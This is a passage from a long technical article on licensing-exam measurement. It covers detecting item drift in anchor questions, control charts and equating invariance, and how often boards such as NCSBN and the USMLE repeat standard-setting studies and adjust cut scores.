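| 0.00 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.08 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.19 |

The robust z flags the first question. The ordinary z barely flags it, because the outlier pulls the mean toward itself and inflates the standard deviation. With eight questions, an ordinary z can never exceed about 2.5, however extreme the outlier.

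If the program leaves the first question in the anchor, the eight questions appear to have become 0.11 logits easier on average. The program assumes this is because the two analyses have different zero points, so it adds 0.11 to every new difficulty and ability estimate. Without the first question it would add 0.01, so every ability estimate is about 0.1 logits too high, while the cut in logits stays the same. On a 100-question test with a cut near 70, candidates now need about two fewer correct answers to pass. If abilities have a standard deviation of one logit and 72 percent of candidates should have passed, about 75 percent will.

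Some programs use the robust z only after another check fails. Under South Carolina's rules for its school tests, as Huynh and Meyer describe them, analysts first compare the old and new difficulties of the anchor questions. If the two sets correlate at 0.95 or more and the ratio of their standard deviations is between 0.9 and 1.1, they keep every question. Otherwise they remove questions, starting with the largest robust z, until both conditions hold or they have removed 20 percent.

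These rules could let the leaked question through. Suppose the old difficulties of the eight questions have a standard deviation of one logit and are unrelated to the changes. The correlation is then 0.96 and the ratio is 1.04, so the question stays in and the 0.1-logit error goes into every score. If the standard deviation were 0.8 instead, the correlation would be 0.94 and the analysts would remove the question. Whether they catch the same leak therefore depends on how widely the anchor questions happen to vary in difficulty that year.

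When little has changed, the robust z has the opposite weakness. It can flag a question that has moved by only a few hundredths of a logit, because it measures each question's shift relative to the spread of all the shifts. Even under ideal conditions, a limit of 1.96 flags about 5 percent of stable questions, and research reviewed in Steedle's *Finding Stability* (2022) found actual rates of 8 to 13 percent. NWEA's *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift Study* (2022) found that the robust z flagged 4.2 to 6.9 percent of questions in a set of widely used school tests. If NWEA used the usual limit, that is about what chance would produce, which fits its conclusion that the scales were stable.

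Removing too many questions also does some harm. Steedle took ACT forms that students had taken on two occasions and equated each form to itself, so a perfect equating would have left every score unchanged. He drew a quarter of the questions as an anchor, applied five drift checks and repeated this 100 times. On the first form's English section, which had 19 anchor questions, ACT's own check removed 0.4 questions on average, with a typical equating error of 0.35 raw points. The robust z removed 2.9 questions, with an error of 0.38, and a method based on statistical significance removed 7.3, with an error of 0.46. These differences in error are small compared with the two points at stake in the leaked-question example.

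### When the anchor questions drift together

All these checks compare anchor questions with one another. If all eight questions in the example had leaked and become 0.3 logits easier, no question would stand out. The program would conclude that the candidates were 0.3 logits more able than they were, and it would pass too many of them.

Partial leaks can also make the wrong questions look suspicious. The last column of the table centers the changes on zero, as the software that Stahl and Muckle studied does. Seven questions that barely changed all seem to have become harder, and the leaked question has a displacement of -0.74, just inside the nurse anesthetists' limit of 0.75.

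Stahl and Muckle simulated 81 combinations of test length, number of candidates, and amount and direction of drift. Whenever all the drifting questions became easier, the stable questions appeared to become harder. This false shift was large enough to flag the stable questions only when half the questions had drifted, a situation Stahl and Muckle compare to a serious security breach. When equal numbers of questions became easier and harder, the false shift disappeared. They recommend plotting the displacements, or apparent changes in difficulty, because when a run of questions have all shifted by nearly the same amount, the shift is probably an artifact.

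The robust z still works when a few anchor questions are bad, because they barely affect the median change in difficulty. It fails when most of the anchor has leaked, because the median then reflects the leaked questions and the statistic flags the sound ones. A program needs evidence from outside the anchor to detect a leak that widespread.

### Giving an old form again

A program can check for drift by bringing back an old form. It gives the old and current forms to similar groups at the same time, equates them directly, without the links in between, and compares the result with the conversion it has been using. Suppose the cut was 70 on the old form, and the chain of equatings has since put it at 66 on the current form. If the direct comparison matches 66 on the current form to 68 on the old one, the standard appears to have dropped by two points.

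The SAT program has checked for drift at least twice by giving old forms again. Liu, Curley and Low (2009), in *A Scale Drift Study*, used forms from 1994 and 2001 that students took again in 2005. The verbal scale had drifted up and the math scale had drifted down by a similar amount, so the same performance earned a higher verbal score and a lower math score on the 2001 scale than on the 1994 scale. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test From 2005-2010*, repeated the exercise in 2010 with a 2005 form and found, at most, moderate upward drift in critical reading and mathematics.

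An earlier, indirect study of the same test was more reassuring. *Consistency of SAT I Reasoning Test Score Conversions* (Haberman, Guo and colleagues, 2008) examined the tables that converted raw scores to scaled scores from April 1995 to December 2003 and found them very stable, except at the extremes. The two findings are compatible. Stable tables mean that a given number of correct answers kept earning about the same scaled score. If the questions slowly became easier and the anchors didn't reflect the change, the tables would stay stable while the scale drifted.

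An old form can also give misleading results if some of its questions have gone out of date, because today's candidates will find it harder than equally able candidates did when it was new. The comparison will then convert raw scores on the old form to higher scaled scores than they originally received, which looks like upward drift in the scale. A program should therefore review the old questions before concluding that the scale has drifted. It must also have kept the old form secret for years.

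Programs that cannot reuse a form can compare two chains of equatings that lead to the same form. *Testing for differences in chain equating* (Battauz, 2022) describes work that compared the equated scores from two parallel chains and counted the gap as important only if it exceeded a "difference that matters," conventionally half a reported score point. Agreement between the chains is only weak evidence of stability, because both could share a bias.

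### How much drift changes who passes

Drift matters to a licensing board when it changes pass/fail decisions. *Scale Drift in Equating on a Test That Employs Cut Scores* (Puhan, 2007) examined this with data from three tests, using both parallel equating chains and one long chain. The conversions differed somewhat, but few candidates would have passed under one and failed under another. Puhan cautions that the result might change if the cuts moved, since a scale can be stable at one score and less stable at others.

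Simulations suggest that drift does little harm as long as it is small or balanced. *Rasch Scale Stability in the Presence of Item Parameter and Trait Drift* (2012) found that a Rasch scale could stay stable for about 15 years, give or take three, if questions drifted little and candidates' ability changed only modestly from one period to the next. Substantial drift could shorten that period dramatically. *The Impact of Item Parameter Drift in Computer Adaptive Testing (CAT)* varied the number of drifting questions, the size of the drift and the size of the question pool, and reported negligible differences in wrong passes and wrong fails.

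Lunz and Bergstrom (1995), in *Item Recalibration and Stability*, re-estimated question difficulties from small groups of 30 to 100 candidates. The difficulties were unstable, but no candidate's ability estimate moved by more than its standard error of 0.3 logits. This is less reassuring about drift in one direction, because a shift of 0.1 logits, though well within one candidate's standard error, raises the pass rate by three points in the leaked-question example.

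### Control charts

Re-administering an old form is slow, and many programs release scores soon after each exam. Lee and von Davier (2013) argue in *Monitoring Scale Scores over Time via Quality Control Charts* that traditional drift checks cannot catch unusual results in time, and they propose monitoring scores continuously with methods from manufacturing. Von Davier (2012) notes in *The Use of Quality Control and Data Mining Techniques for Monitoring Scaled Scores* that programs that test almost every day need this most, because errors accumulate faster along their chains of equated forms.

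A control chart plots one figure for each exam date, such as the mean score or the pass rate, against a center line and two limits. In *Quality Control Charts*, Schafer, Coverdale and colleagues explain that the analyst must decide how often to sample, how large each sample should be, and where to put the lines. The usual limits are three standard errors above and below the center. In a stable program, about three figures in 1,000 fall outside them.

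Suppose 400 candidates take an exam on each date and 72 percent normally pass. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the limits are about 65.3 and 78.7 percent. If the leaked question raises the true pass rate to 75.4 percent, the chance of crossing the upper limit on any one date is about 6 percent, and the program would wait an average of 16 dates for an alarm.

For small, lasting shifts like this one, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends charts that add up past deviations. In the cumulative-sum version, the analyst subtracts an allowance of 0.5 from each date's deviation, measured in standard errors, and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero if it goes negative. The leak raises the pass rate by 1.5 standard errors, so the total grows by about 1 per date and crosses a limit of 5 after five or six dates.

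Ordinary seasonal changes will set off false alarms unless the program allows for them. Haberman and colleagues found substantial seasonal variation in average SAT scores and a slight upward trend. Lee and Haberman (2013), in *Harmonic Regression and Scale Stability*, explain that many standard methods of seasonal adjustment need evenly spaced data over many years, which a new and frequently given test lacks. Lee and von Davier first adjust for the usual variation, then use a statistical test to look for a change point, the date on which the average shifted. They detected an unusual change in the scores of an international language test this way.

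An alarm on a control chart shows only that something changed. The scale may have drifted, or the candidates may be different.

### Whether the link is the same for every group

A program can also test whether equating gives the same conversion, as it should, whichever group of candidates supplies the data. If repeat candidates have already seen some of the anchor questions, a conversion calculated from them alone will differ from one calculated from first-time candidates. The cut would then depend partly on how many repeat candidates took the exam.

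Dorans and Holland proposed a measure of this in 2000. At each score on the new form, the program calculates the equivalent old-form score for each group separately and for everyone together, then combines the differences:

RMSD = √(sum of w × (group's score - overall score)²) / standard deviation

Here w is the group's share of candidates. Suppose a raw score of 66 on the new form matches 70.0 on the old form for all candidates together. When the match is calculated separately for each group, 66 matches 70.3 for first-time candidates educated in the country (60 percent of the total), 69.6 for first-time candidates educated abroad (25 percent) and 69.4 for repeat candidates (15 percent). The square root is 0.38 points, or 0.04 after dividing by a standard deviation of 10.

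The gap for repeat candidates is 0.6, which is over the conventional half-point limit. The average gap is only 0.38, which looks acceptable, because repeat candidates are a small share of the total. A program should check the gap for each group as well as the average, particularly near the cut.

Kim and Kolen (2010) found some evidence that repeat candidates affect equating, to a degree that differed by gender. Other programs check for gender differences in equating when they revise a test. *Invariance of Linkings of the Revised 2005 SAT Reasoning Test to the SAT I* (Liu, Feigenbaum and Dorans, 2005) examined whether the link between prototypes of the new test and the old test was the same for male and female students.

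### Why a changing pass rate is weak evidence

As the NCLEX figures showed, a change in who takes an exam can move the pass rate even if the standard stays the same. The pass rate can also hold steady while the standard drifts. The table below shows an invented exam over two years. In the second year, a smaller share of candidates are domestically educated first-time takers, and an undetected leak has added 0.1 logits to everyone's score.

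| Group | Share, year 1 | Pass rate, year 1 | Share, year 2 | Pass rate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time, educated in the country | 70% | 87.0% | 60% | 89.1% |
| First-time, educated abroad | 15% | 50.0% | 22% | 54.2% |
| Repeat | 15% | 45.0% | 18% | 49.2% |
| All candidates | 100% | 75.2% | 100% | 74.2% |

The overall pass rate fell by one point, too little to cause concern. Without the leak, the change in the candidate mix would have lowered it to 71.3 percent. To separate the two effects, the program applies the second year's pass rates to the first year's mix. That gives 77.9 percent, a rise of nearly three points that the mix cannot explain.

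The rise could still be real, because every group might have prepared better. To find out, the program has to check the anchor questions, an old form or some other evidence that does not depend on the pass rate.

Another simple precaution is to compare pass rates from the same season in different years. Kaplan's *NCLEX Pass Rates 2026* (2026) reproduces NCSBN's figures for the registered-nurse exam, which show that 72.3 percent of candidates passed in the first quarter of 2026. That is about three points above the rate for all of 2025 (69.1 percent), but less than one point above the rate for the first quarter of 2025 (71.6 percent).

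| Group | First quarter, 2025 | First quarter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First-time, educated in the US | about 88% | 86.8% |
| Repeat, educated in the US | 51.4% | 52.4% |
| First-time, educated abroad | 46.6% | 51.6% |
| Repeat, educated abroad | 30.2% | 32.4% |
| All candidates | 71.6% | 72.3% |

First-time candidates educated abroad gained five points, while those educated in the United States did slightly worse. If the scale had become more lenient, every group should have gained, so uniform drift is an unlikely explanation, though this does not show why the candidates educated abroad improved.

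The same breakdown helps test explanations for a fall in the pass rate. Kaplan, which sells preparation courses for the exam, attributes the lower pass rate in 2025 to overconfidence after the high rates of 2024, disrupted training during the pandemic, and a larger share of repeat candidates and candidates educated abroad. Overconfidence and disrupted training would lower the rates within groups, whereas a change in the mix of candidates would lower the overall rate without changing the rates within groups.

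Equating can separate changes in question difficulty from changes in candidate ability, as it did for the Korean medical licensing exam. Yim and Huh (2006), in *Test Equating of the Medical Licensing Examination in 2003 and 2004*, linked the two exams, which had 500 and 550 questions, through 30 common questions. On the common scale, average difficulty fell from -0.96 to -1.46, so the second exam was easier, while average ability rose from 0.01 to 0.95, nearly a full standard deviation.

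That is a very large gain for successive classes of medical graduates. The accuracy of the split depends on the 30 common questions. If candidates in 2004 had already seen some of them, the calculation would have overstated the gain in ability.

Programs can also check for drift by comparing repeat candidates' scores on the two exams. *A Cautionary Tale about Item Equating with Fluctuating Samples* (Royal and Raddatz, 2013) describes a scenario in which an analyst finds that nearly all repeat candidates scored lower on their second attempt, despite extra study. The analyst's own drift check caused the drop. More candidates than usual were retaking the exam after failing, and their answers made many sound anchor questions look unstable. The analyst removed those questions from the anchor, which made the scale jump.

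Richard Smith, editor of the Journal of Applied Measurement, objected that this should not happen if the data fit the Rasch model, because a weaker group would find every question harder by the same amount. The uneven shifts meant that some questions worked differently for repeat candidates, so he recommended testing for that before equating. Royal and Raddatz note that many analysts avoid the problem by using only first-time candidates to equate forms.

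### When the meaning of the cut changes

A program can pass all these statistical checks even though the meaning of its cut score has changed. The American Board of Family Medicine compared its one-day exam with a newer format in which doctors answer a few questions at a time over a longer period. Chadha and colleagues report that many questions became easier in the new format, which they attributed to extra time (five minutes per question instead of 1.3) and the freedom to consult references. Question difficulties in the two formats correlated at only 0.56, compared with 0.96 for the nurse anesthetists, who could not use references in either format.

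A doctor who reaches a given score with five minutes and a reference book has shown something different from one who reaches it from memory. A board might reasonably prefer the first kind of evidence, since doctors look things up at work. But that is a decision about the performance standard, and the board can't settle it with a displacement figure.

Boards therefore need people to review the standard as well as the statistics. In guidance posted by the International Association of Forensic Nurses, the company Castle Worldwide recommends that the annual review of candidates also cover how accurate the equating is, how individual questions performed, and evidence that candidates' capabilities have changed. The panel then either confirms that the standard is still relevant or sets a date for a new one.

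## How often do licensing and certification bodies repeat the standard-setting study?

An annual review can show a board that its standard may be out of date, but a fresh panel of experts judges what the standard should be only in a new standard-setting study. Many programs hold one every three to five years. That interval comes from accreditation guidance and professional habit, and little research supports it.

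### What the accreditation rules ask for

The National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA) accredits certification programs in the United States. Its standards contain both requirements ("must") and commentary ("should"). A program must conduct a practice analysis often enough to keep the exam's content current and must re-evaluate its passing standard "frequently enough to reflect current practice." The requirements set no interval for either.

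In its commentary, NCCA gives a general guideline of one practice analysis every five years. An interval of one to three years may suit a fast-changing occupation, and seven or eight may be acceptable where the content changes slowly. NCCA adds that there is "no definitive rule," and that each program should choose its own time frame and explain the choice.

The commentary in the 2014 edition, as quoted by Fabrey and colleagues, calls for a standard-setting study after every practice analysis "at a minimum." Fabrey and colleagues concluded that certification bodies will generally reassess their passing standards about every five years.

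That edition no longer applies. According to the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *NCCA Standards and Revisions*, a committee approved a new one in October 2021, and programs have had to meet it since the January 2023 application deadline. The September 2021 draft kept the intervals for practice analyses but loosened the link to the cut score. It said a program should "examine the performance standard" whenever the exam's specification changes significantly, for example after a practice analysis. Under that wording, a program whose practice analysis found little change could argue that it did not need a new panel. The draft was firmer that programs should generally not use standard-setting studies as a substitute for equating.

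Two broader documents give no specific interval either. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations published in 2014, call for periodic checks that a scale has stayed stable. ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people, requires them to keep their practice analysis current and to review the whole certification scheme systematically. The Castle Worldwide guidance posted by the International Association of Forensic Nurses notes that testing standards recommend no specific frequency for setting a new passing standard.

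### The three-year cycle of the NCLEX

NCSBN has published decades of records about how it reviews the nursing exam. The review cycle began after state boards at a regional meeting discussed a higher failure rate on the July 1988 exam for registered nurses (NCSBN, 1989). The board of directors told its staff to explain in writing how that exam's standard came about and to recommend changes to the procedure. It also proposed that NCSBN conduct standard setting for each exam every three years, in step with the practice analyses whenever possible. The failure rate may well have prompted the proposal.

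The state boards' delegates adopted the three-year review in 1989, and NCSBN still cites that motion when it announces a decision. The delegates also required a practice analysis at least every three years, according to NCSBN's *Forging New Frontiers with Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*. A glossary in NCSBN (1990) adds that the organization held a standard-setting session every time the test plan, its name for the specification, changed. Today the rule is every three years or when the test plan changes. NCSBN also reviews the test plan every three years, so the two dates normally coincide.

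At each review, the board typically considers four kinds of information:

- the panel's recommendation, which comes from a modified Angoff procedure and statistical methods that temper the judges' ratings
- the history of the passing standard and of candidates' results since 1994
- an annual survey that asks employers and educators how competent new nurses are
- data on how well prepared high school graduates are if they want to go into nursing

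The last item is surprising, because nursing is no easier when school leavers are weaker. The data could help the board predict how many candidates will fail, but they are not a reason to lower the cut score.

In a review described by NCSBN (2013), the board voted in December 2012 to raise the registered-nurse cut from -0.16 to 0.00 logits. The change took effect on April 1, 2013, together with a new test plan, and was to last until March 31, 2016. A panel of 12 nurses had supported a higher standard, and NCSBN had surveyed educators, directors of nursing in hospitals and administrators of long-term care homes. The board's reason was that newly licensed nurses were caring for sicker patients. NCSBN (2006) had given the same reason for the 2007 increase, which a panel of 11 supported. The 2013 announcement did not include the panel's recommended cut, so the public could not tell whether the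 board had adopted exactly that value.

### What the record shows

NCSBN's *2025 NCLEX Examination Statistics* (2026) lists every decision since the exam became adaptive in April 1994. The cuts are in logits.

| Registered nurses, from | Cut | Practical nurses, from | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1994 | -0.48 | April 1994 | -0.56 |
| October 1995 | -0.42 | October 1996 | -0.51 |
| April 1998 | -0.35 | April 1999 | -0.47 |
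| April 2001 | kept | April 2002 | kept |
| April 2004 | -0.28 | April 2005 | -0.42 |
| April 2007 | -0.21 | April 2008 | -0.37 |
| April 2010 | -0.16 | April 2011 | -0.27 |
| April 2013 | 0.00 | April 2014 | -0.21 |
| April 2016 | kept | April 2017 | kept |
| April 2019 | kept | March 2020 | -0.18 |
| April 2023 | kept | April 2023 | kept |
| April 2026 | kept | April 2026 | kept |

After 1994, the board made 11 decisions on each exam. It raised a cut score 13 times, kept it nine times and never lowered it. If the changes had only reflected chance differences between panels, some should have been decreases. Either nursing demanded more of new entrants, or the judges and the board consistently leaned toward higher standards. The record is not enough to tell which.

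The increases were small individually but had a noticeable combined effect. A candidate exactly at the 1994 cut for registered nurses would have a 38 percent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0.00, compared with 50 percent for a candidate at today's cut. This comparison assumes that the logit scale kept the same meaning over the 19 years of increases, but in the simulations described earlier, a Rasch scale with little drift stayed stable for about 15 years.

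Most of the increases were also smaller than the 0.1 logits that one leaked anchor question added to every score in the earlier example, so an undetected leak could have canceled a typical increase. The pass rates are consistent with this but do not establish it. Among first-time candidates educated in the United States, the rate fell by two or three points in 1998, 2004 and 2007, when the standard rose, and recovered most or all of the loss within a few years. After the largest increase, in 2013, the rate dropped from 90 percent to 83 percent and did not get back to 88 percent until 2018. Nursing schools may have adjusted their teaching to the new standard, but slow drift in the scale would produce the same pattern.

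The board upheld both cuts at its two most recent reviews. The first decision came in December 2022, before the exam's redesign took effect. For the second, NCSBN convened new panels for both exams in 2025. NCSBN (2026) reports that the board considered the panels' results along with other information and voted to keep the standards for another three years. The board has now upheld the registered-nurse cut at four consecutive reviews. That cut has been 0.00 since April 2013 and is due to stay there until 2029.

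The board has missed its three-year schedule once. It left the registered-nurse cut score unchanged in April 2019, and its next decision took effect in April 2023, a year late. The most likely reason is the exam redesign, which took effect the same day.

### Intervals at other programs

Other programs vary in what they commit to. The National Board of Osteopathic Medical Examiners (NBOME) owns COMLEX-USA, the US licensing exam for osteopathic physicians. According to NBOME's *Standard Setting*, the board reviews the standard for each of the exam's three levels every three to five years. It reviewed Level 1 in May 2019 and again in 2024, at the long end of that range. For each review, the board surveys students, residents, deans and residency program directors, and then holds a panel.

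NBOME's panelists use the Angoff method and the Hofstee method. In the Hofstee method, each panelist judges the result as a whole by giving the lowest and highest acceptable cut and the lowest and highest acceptable failure rate. Suppose the averages are 60 and 75 percent correct for the cut, and 5 and 25 percent for the failure rate. The analyst draws a straight line from the point where a cut of 60 fails 25 percent of candidates to the point where a cut of 75 fails 5 percent. The recommended cut is where that line crosses the curve showing the percentage of candidates who would actually fail at each cut. If 12 percent of candidates scored below 65 and 20 percent below 70, the two cross at about 67.

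When the two methods give similar cuts, NBOME takes each as validating the other. The agreement is weaker evidence if the same people make both sets of judgments, because a lenient panel could be lenient in both. In its final review, NBOME also considers recent trends in candidates' results and the political, social and educational implications of the data.

The American Board of Physical Therapy Specialties (ABPTS) certifies specialists in ten fields and commits only to "periodic" studies. Its *Specialty Certification Examination Standard Setting* gives the year of the latest study in each field, and all ten took place between 2023 and 2026, which would fit a cycle of about four years. The American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology (ABPN) also holds its studies periodically. Its *Standard Setting* describes a two-day meeting at which committee chairs and other certified physicians review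 every question on the exam. ABPN then uses equating to apply the same standard to other forms of the exam until the next study.

| Program | Interval between studies | Method | Prompt for an early review |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCLEX (nurses) | Three years | Modified Angoff with statistical compromise methods, surveys | A change in the test plan |
| COMLEX-USA (osteopathic physicians) | Three to five years | Modified Angoff, Hofstee, surveys | None named |
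| ABPTS (physical therapy specialists) | "Periodic"; all ten fields since 2023 | Chosen to suit each specialty | None named, though studies follow changes in practice |
| ABPN (psychiatrists and neurologists) | "Periodic" | Two-day panel that reviews every question | None named |
| Castle Worldwide's advice to programs | No fixed interval; annual check | Usually an Angoff-type method | A change in candidates, equating or question data |

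### The case for a fixed calendar

A fixed date forces a board to hold a review that it could otherwise easily put off every year. Panels cost money and take up experts' time. A higher cut score will upset candidates, schools and employers who are short of staff, and a lower one can look like negligence. Nothing in the daily running of the exam will show that the standard is obsolete, either.

A regular schedule also makes a standard-setting study easier to defend, whatever the result. If a board calls a study in the middle of a dispute, people will assume that it wants a particular answer. One such dispute followed the July 1988 exam, when a state asked NCSBN to let candidates who had failed take a reserve form before the next regular date, and NCSBN declined.

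Gradual change is another reason to repeat the study on a schedule. NCSBN twice raised its standard because new nurses were caring for sicker patients. That change presumably happened over many years, so it would have been hard to say when it called for a review.

More frequent reviews also keep each change in the cut score smaller. If NCSBN had reviewed the registered-nurse standard every six years from 2001, and had still set the same cuts for 2007 and 2013, it would have raised the cut by 0.14 logits in 2007 and 0.21 in 2013. The actual increase of 0.16 in 2013 came with a fall of seven percentage points in the pass rate for first-time candidates educated in the United States. Seven percent of the 192,916 such candidates who took the exam in 2025 would be about 13,500 people.

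Castle Worldwide objects that a fixed schedule can limit a program's ability to respond when its candidates or requirements change. On the NCLEX timetable, a new standard takes effect about nine months after the panel's scheduled meeting. If nursing changed significantly in August 2025, just after the date set for the last registered-nurse panel, and the next round followed the same timetable, a new standard would not take effect until April 2029. For a program with a five-year cycle and the same nine-month lag, the wait could be nearly six years.

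In practice, a board with a review already scheduled has a good excuse to leave a problem until then, even if the schedule sets only the longest permissible interval and the board can act sooner. NCSBN words its own rule this way.

A decision to keep the cut score is useful if the panel was free to recommend a different one. Fixed reviews can still seem pointless when four in a row leave the cut where it was, but a board cannot know beforehand that a review will change nothing. The more serious worry is that repeated reviews become a formality. NCSBN's board sees the history of the passing standard alongside the panel's findings, which gives it context but may also lead it to keep the existing standard by default.

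### The case for event triggers

An event trigger ties the review to a change in practice. If a new drug, device or law changes what practitioners do, the program should respond, whatever the year. Fabrey and colleagues use the term "triggering events" for changes in what consumers, employers, applicants or the policymaking body expect of the certification. They advise a board to consider re-evaluating its cut score when the cut no longer serves the program's purpose.

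When an event is supposed to trigger a new study, somebody has to decide that the event has happened, and it is usually the same board that would pay for the study. NCCA's phrase "significant specification changes" makes it easy for a board to conclude that a change was not significant. A fixed interval, such as three years, is crude but avoids disputes about whether a study is due.

Boards may also react to the wrong events. Fabrey and colleagues remark that many programs still rely on the pass rate as their main evidence that a standard is valid, even though the standard is supposed to be independent of it. They write that a program would almost certainly adjust its cut score or hold a new study if everyone or no one passed. That is sensible in such extreme cases, but smaller changes in the pass rate are too weak as evidence to serve as a trigger.

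Programs could set better triggers by stating in advance what evidence would call for a new study. A program might commit to one if a practice analysis changes more than a stated share of the test specification, or if the program relaxes its eligibility rules. The annual check that Castle Worldwide recommends could supply some of this evidence, and NCSBN's annual survey of employers and educators already gives its board information about new nurses between reviews.

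A program can avoid most of the objections to each approach by using both and reviewing at whichever date comes first. In the NCLEX's one long gap between reviews, the exam's redesign seems to have delayed the registered-nurse review by a year, whereas this rule would have required one in 2022. NCSBN could reasonably answer that a 2022 study would have set a standard for an exam that was about to be replaced.

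### Whether five years has any evidence behind it

The five-year interval between standard-setting studies is a convention. NCCA presents it as a guideline, and Fabrey and colleagues, in an overview for the credentialing industry's own institute, list the frequency of studies among the areas that need further discussion. Research on drift doesn't provide evidence for the interval, because it measures how long a scale stays stable, whereas the reason for a new panel has to be that the occupation, or what people expect of it, has changed.

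A calculation suggests why an interval of several years might be sensible. From 1994 to 2013, NCSBN raised the registered-nurse cut by an average of 0.025 logits a year. If the individual recommendations of 12 judges have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, their average has a standard error of 0.3/√12, or about 0.087 logits. A job whose real demands rose at the NCSBN rate would take about three and a half years to change by that much. For a board that convened a panel every year and adopted its recommendation, changes in the cut score would mostly reflect differences between panels.

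The 0.3 is invented, and the rate of 0.025 describes the board's decisions, which may not match how fast nursing has actually changed. Still, the calculation shows that the right interval between studies depends on how fast the job changes compared with how much panels disagree. If the demands of the job rose by 0.1 logits a year, the increase would exceed the panel's standard error in less than a year, and by the end of a five-year cycle the cut score would be half a logit too low.

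Larger panels allow shorter intervals between reviews because their averages are more precise, but halving the error takes four times as many judges. A board can also review more often without reacting to noise if it moves the cut score only when other evidence agrees with the panel. NCSBN appears to work this way. It based its 2020 increase for practical nurses on a panel of ten experts and on surveys from 2017 to 2019. However, the increase was only 0.03 logits, and on the assumptions above, ten judges could not have distinguished a change of that size from no change.

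## What should a program do when the new study gives a different cut?

A second panel will almost never arrive at the same cut score as the first, even if the job hasn't changed. The board then has two cut scores, each backed by experts, and needs to understand why they differ before it chooses one. The new panel may be stricter or more lenient than the old one, or the program may have run the study differently. The job may also have changed, or the public may expect more of the people who do it.

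### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose, as an invented example, that the first study recommended 70, the new one recommends 74, and each has a standard error of 2 points. This means that equally good panels would scatter around their average by about 2 points. The difference between the studies then has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, because an error in either study can widen the gap. Chance alone would produce a gap of 4 points or more, in either direction, about 16 percent of the time. The gap would have to be at least about 5.5 points to pass the usual 5 percent test.

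A board shouldn't wait for a gap that large, though. If the right cut had risen by 4 points, studies this imprecise would show a rise of 5.5 points or more only about 29 percent of the time, and a measured gap of 4 points is weak evidence either way.

The standard error is also easy to underestimate. Programs can calculate it from the spread of the judges' totals, but judges on one panel have the same trainer, use the same description of the minimally competent candidate and hear the same arguments, so their judgments aren't independent. Comparing the cuts set by two panels that work separately in the same month gives a better estimate, since the job can't have changed much in that time.

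To check whether the job has changed, a program can ask the new panel to rate some of the questions the old panel rated. If the ratings rose only on questions about drug interactions, and a practice analysis found that drug interactions now come up more often in the job, a change in the job is a plausible explanation. If the ratings rose equally on every question, the new panel may be stricter, or experts in general may now expect more. The ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations, but surveys of employers and teachers can help because they don't depend on the same dozen judges.

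A change of method can move the cut even when the judges' opinions stay the same. In the Bookmark method, judges receive the questions in order of difficulty and mark the last one that a minimally competent candidate would probably answer correctly. If the program defines "probably" as two chances in three, the Rasch formula puts the cut 0.69 logits above the difficulty of the marked question. If the program defines it as an even chance, the cut equals that difficulty. Judges should mark an earlier question under the two-in-three rule, which would cancel the difference. But if they marked the same question under both rules, the cut would move by 0.69 logits, more than all the NCLEX increases for registered nurses put together. A program that wants to switch methods can avoid mistaking the effect of the method for a change in opinion by having one panel use both methods.

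The National Board of Certification and Recertification for Nurse Anesthetists (NBCRNA) raised its passing standard in 2014 after a Bookmark study. In 2017, a panel used the Angoff and Hofstee methods, and NBCRNA described the results as similar to those of 2014. It is reassuring that different methods gave similar results three years apart, but the announcement does not give either panel's number, so "similar" could mean a gap of a point or two. The 2017 panel also had to judge whether the existing standard was appropriate, which may have drawn its members toward that standard.

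### How much weight the new number deserves

If the board has no reason to think the job has changed, it has two estimates of the same quantity and should not discard either. With equal standard errors, the best estimate is halfway between them, at 72. The more the job may have changed since the first study, the more the new panel should count. A simple formula for its weight is:

w = (A + C) / (A + B + C)

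A is the squared standard error of the old cut, B is that of the new recommendation, and C is the square of how much the board thinks the right cut could plausibly have changed since the last study. The new cut is the old one plus w times the gap. The table applies this to the invented figures.

| What the board believes | Weight on the new panel | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| The job has not changed, and three earlier panels averaged 70 | 0.25 | 71.0 |
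| The job has not changed, and one earlier panel recommended 70 | 0.50 | 72.0 |
| The right cut may have moved by about 2 points | 0.67 | 72.7 |
| The right cut may have moved by about 4 points | 0.83 | 73.3 |

The result depends heavily on C, which no panel can supply. A board needs a practice analysis or a survey to estimate C, and without either it is guessing. The formula works only if the program has equated the old cut to the current form. It also treats a cut that is too high as no worse than one that is too low, which a board may not accept.

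### The US Medical Licensing Examination

Most physicians in the United States must pass the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a series of exams called Steps. Step 1 covers the science behind medicine, and Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK) covers patient care. A Management Committee sets and monitors the passing standards and reviews each one in depth every three to four years, according to ECFMG's *Review of USMLE Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (CK) Minimum Passing Performance*.

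The committee has raised the Step 2 CK standard at both of its most recent reviews. A 2014 review had set the cut at 209, according to WordDisk's *USMLE Step 2CK*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. The committee raised it to 214 (USMLE, *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2022*, 2022) and then to 218 (USMLE, *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025*, 2025). The Step 1 cut rose from 194 to 196 (USMLE, *Change to Step 1 Passing Standard begins January 26, 2022*, 2021), and in December 2024 the committee voted to leave it there (USMLE, 2024).

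| Exam | Committee meeting | Decision | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | December 2021 | 194 to 196 | January 26, 2022 |
| Step 2 CK | April 2022 | 209 to 214 | July 1, 2022 |
| Step 1 | December 2024 | Kept | No change |
| Step 2 CK | June 2025 | 214 to 218 | July 1, 2025 |

The committee includes people with experience on state medical boards, faculty from medical schools and residency programs, practicing physicians, residents and members of the public. For its two latest decisions it considered the same four kinds of evidence:

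- recommendations from panels of physicians and educators who had no affiliation with the USMLE
- surveys that asked residency directors, medical school faculty, state licensing representatives and examinees whether the current standard was appropriate
- trends in examinees' performance
- the precision of the scores and its effect on who passes

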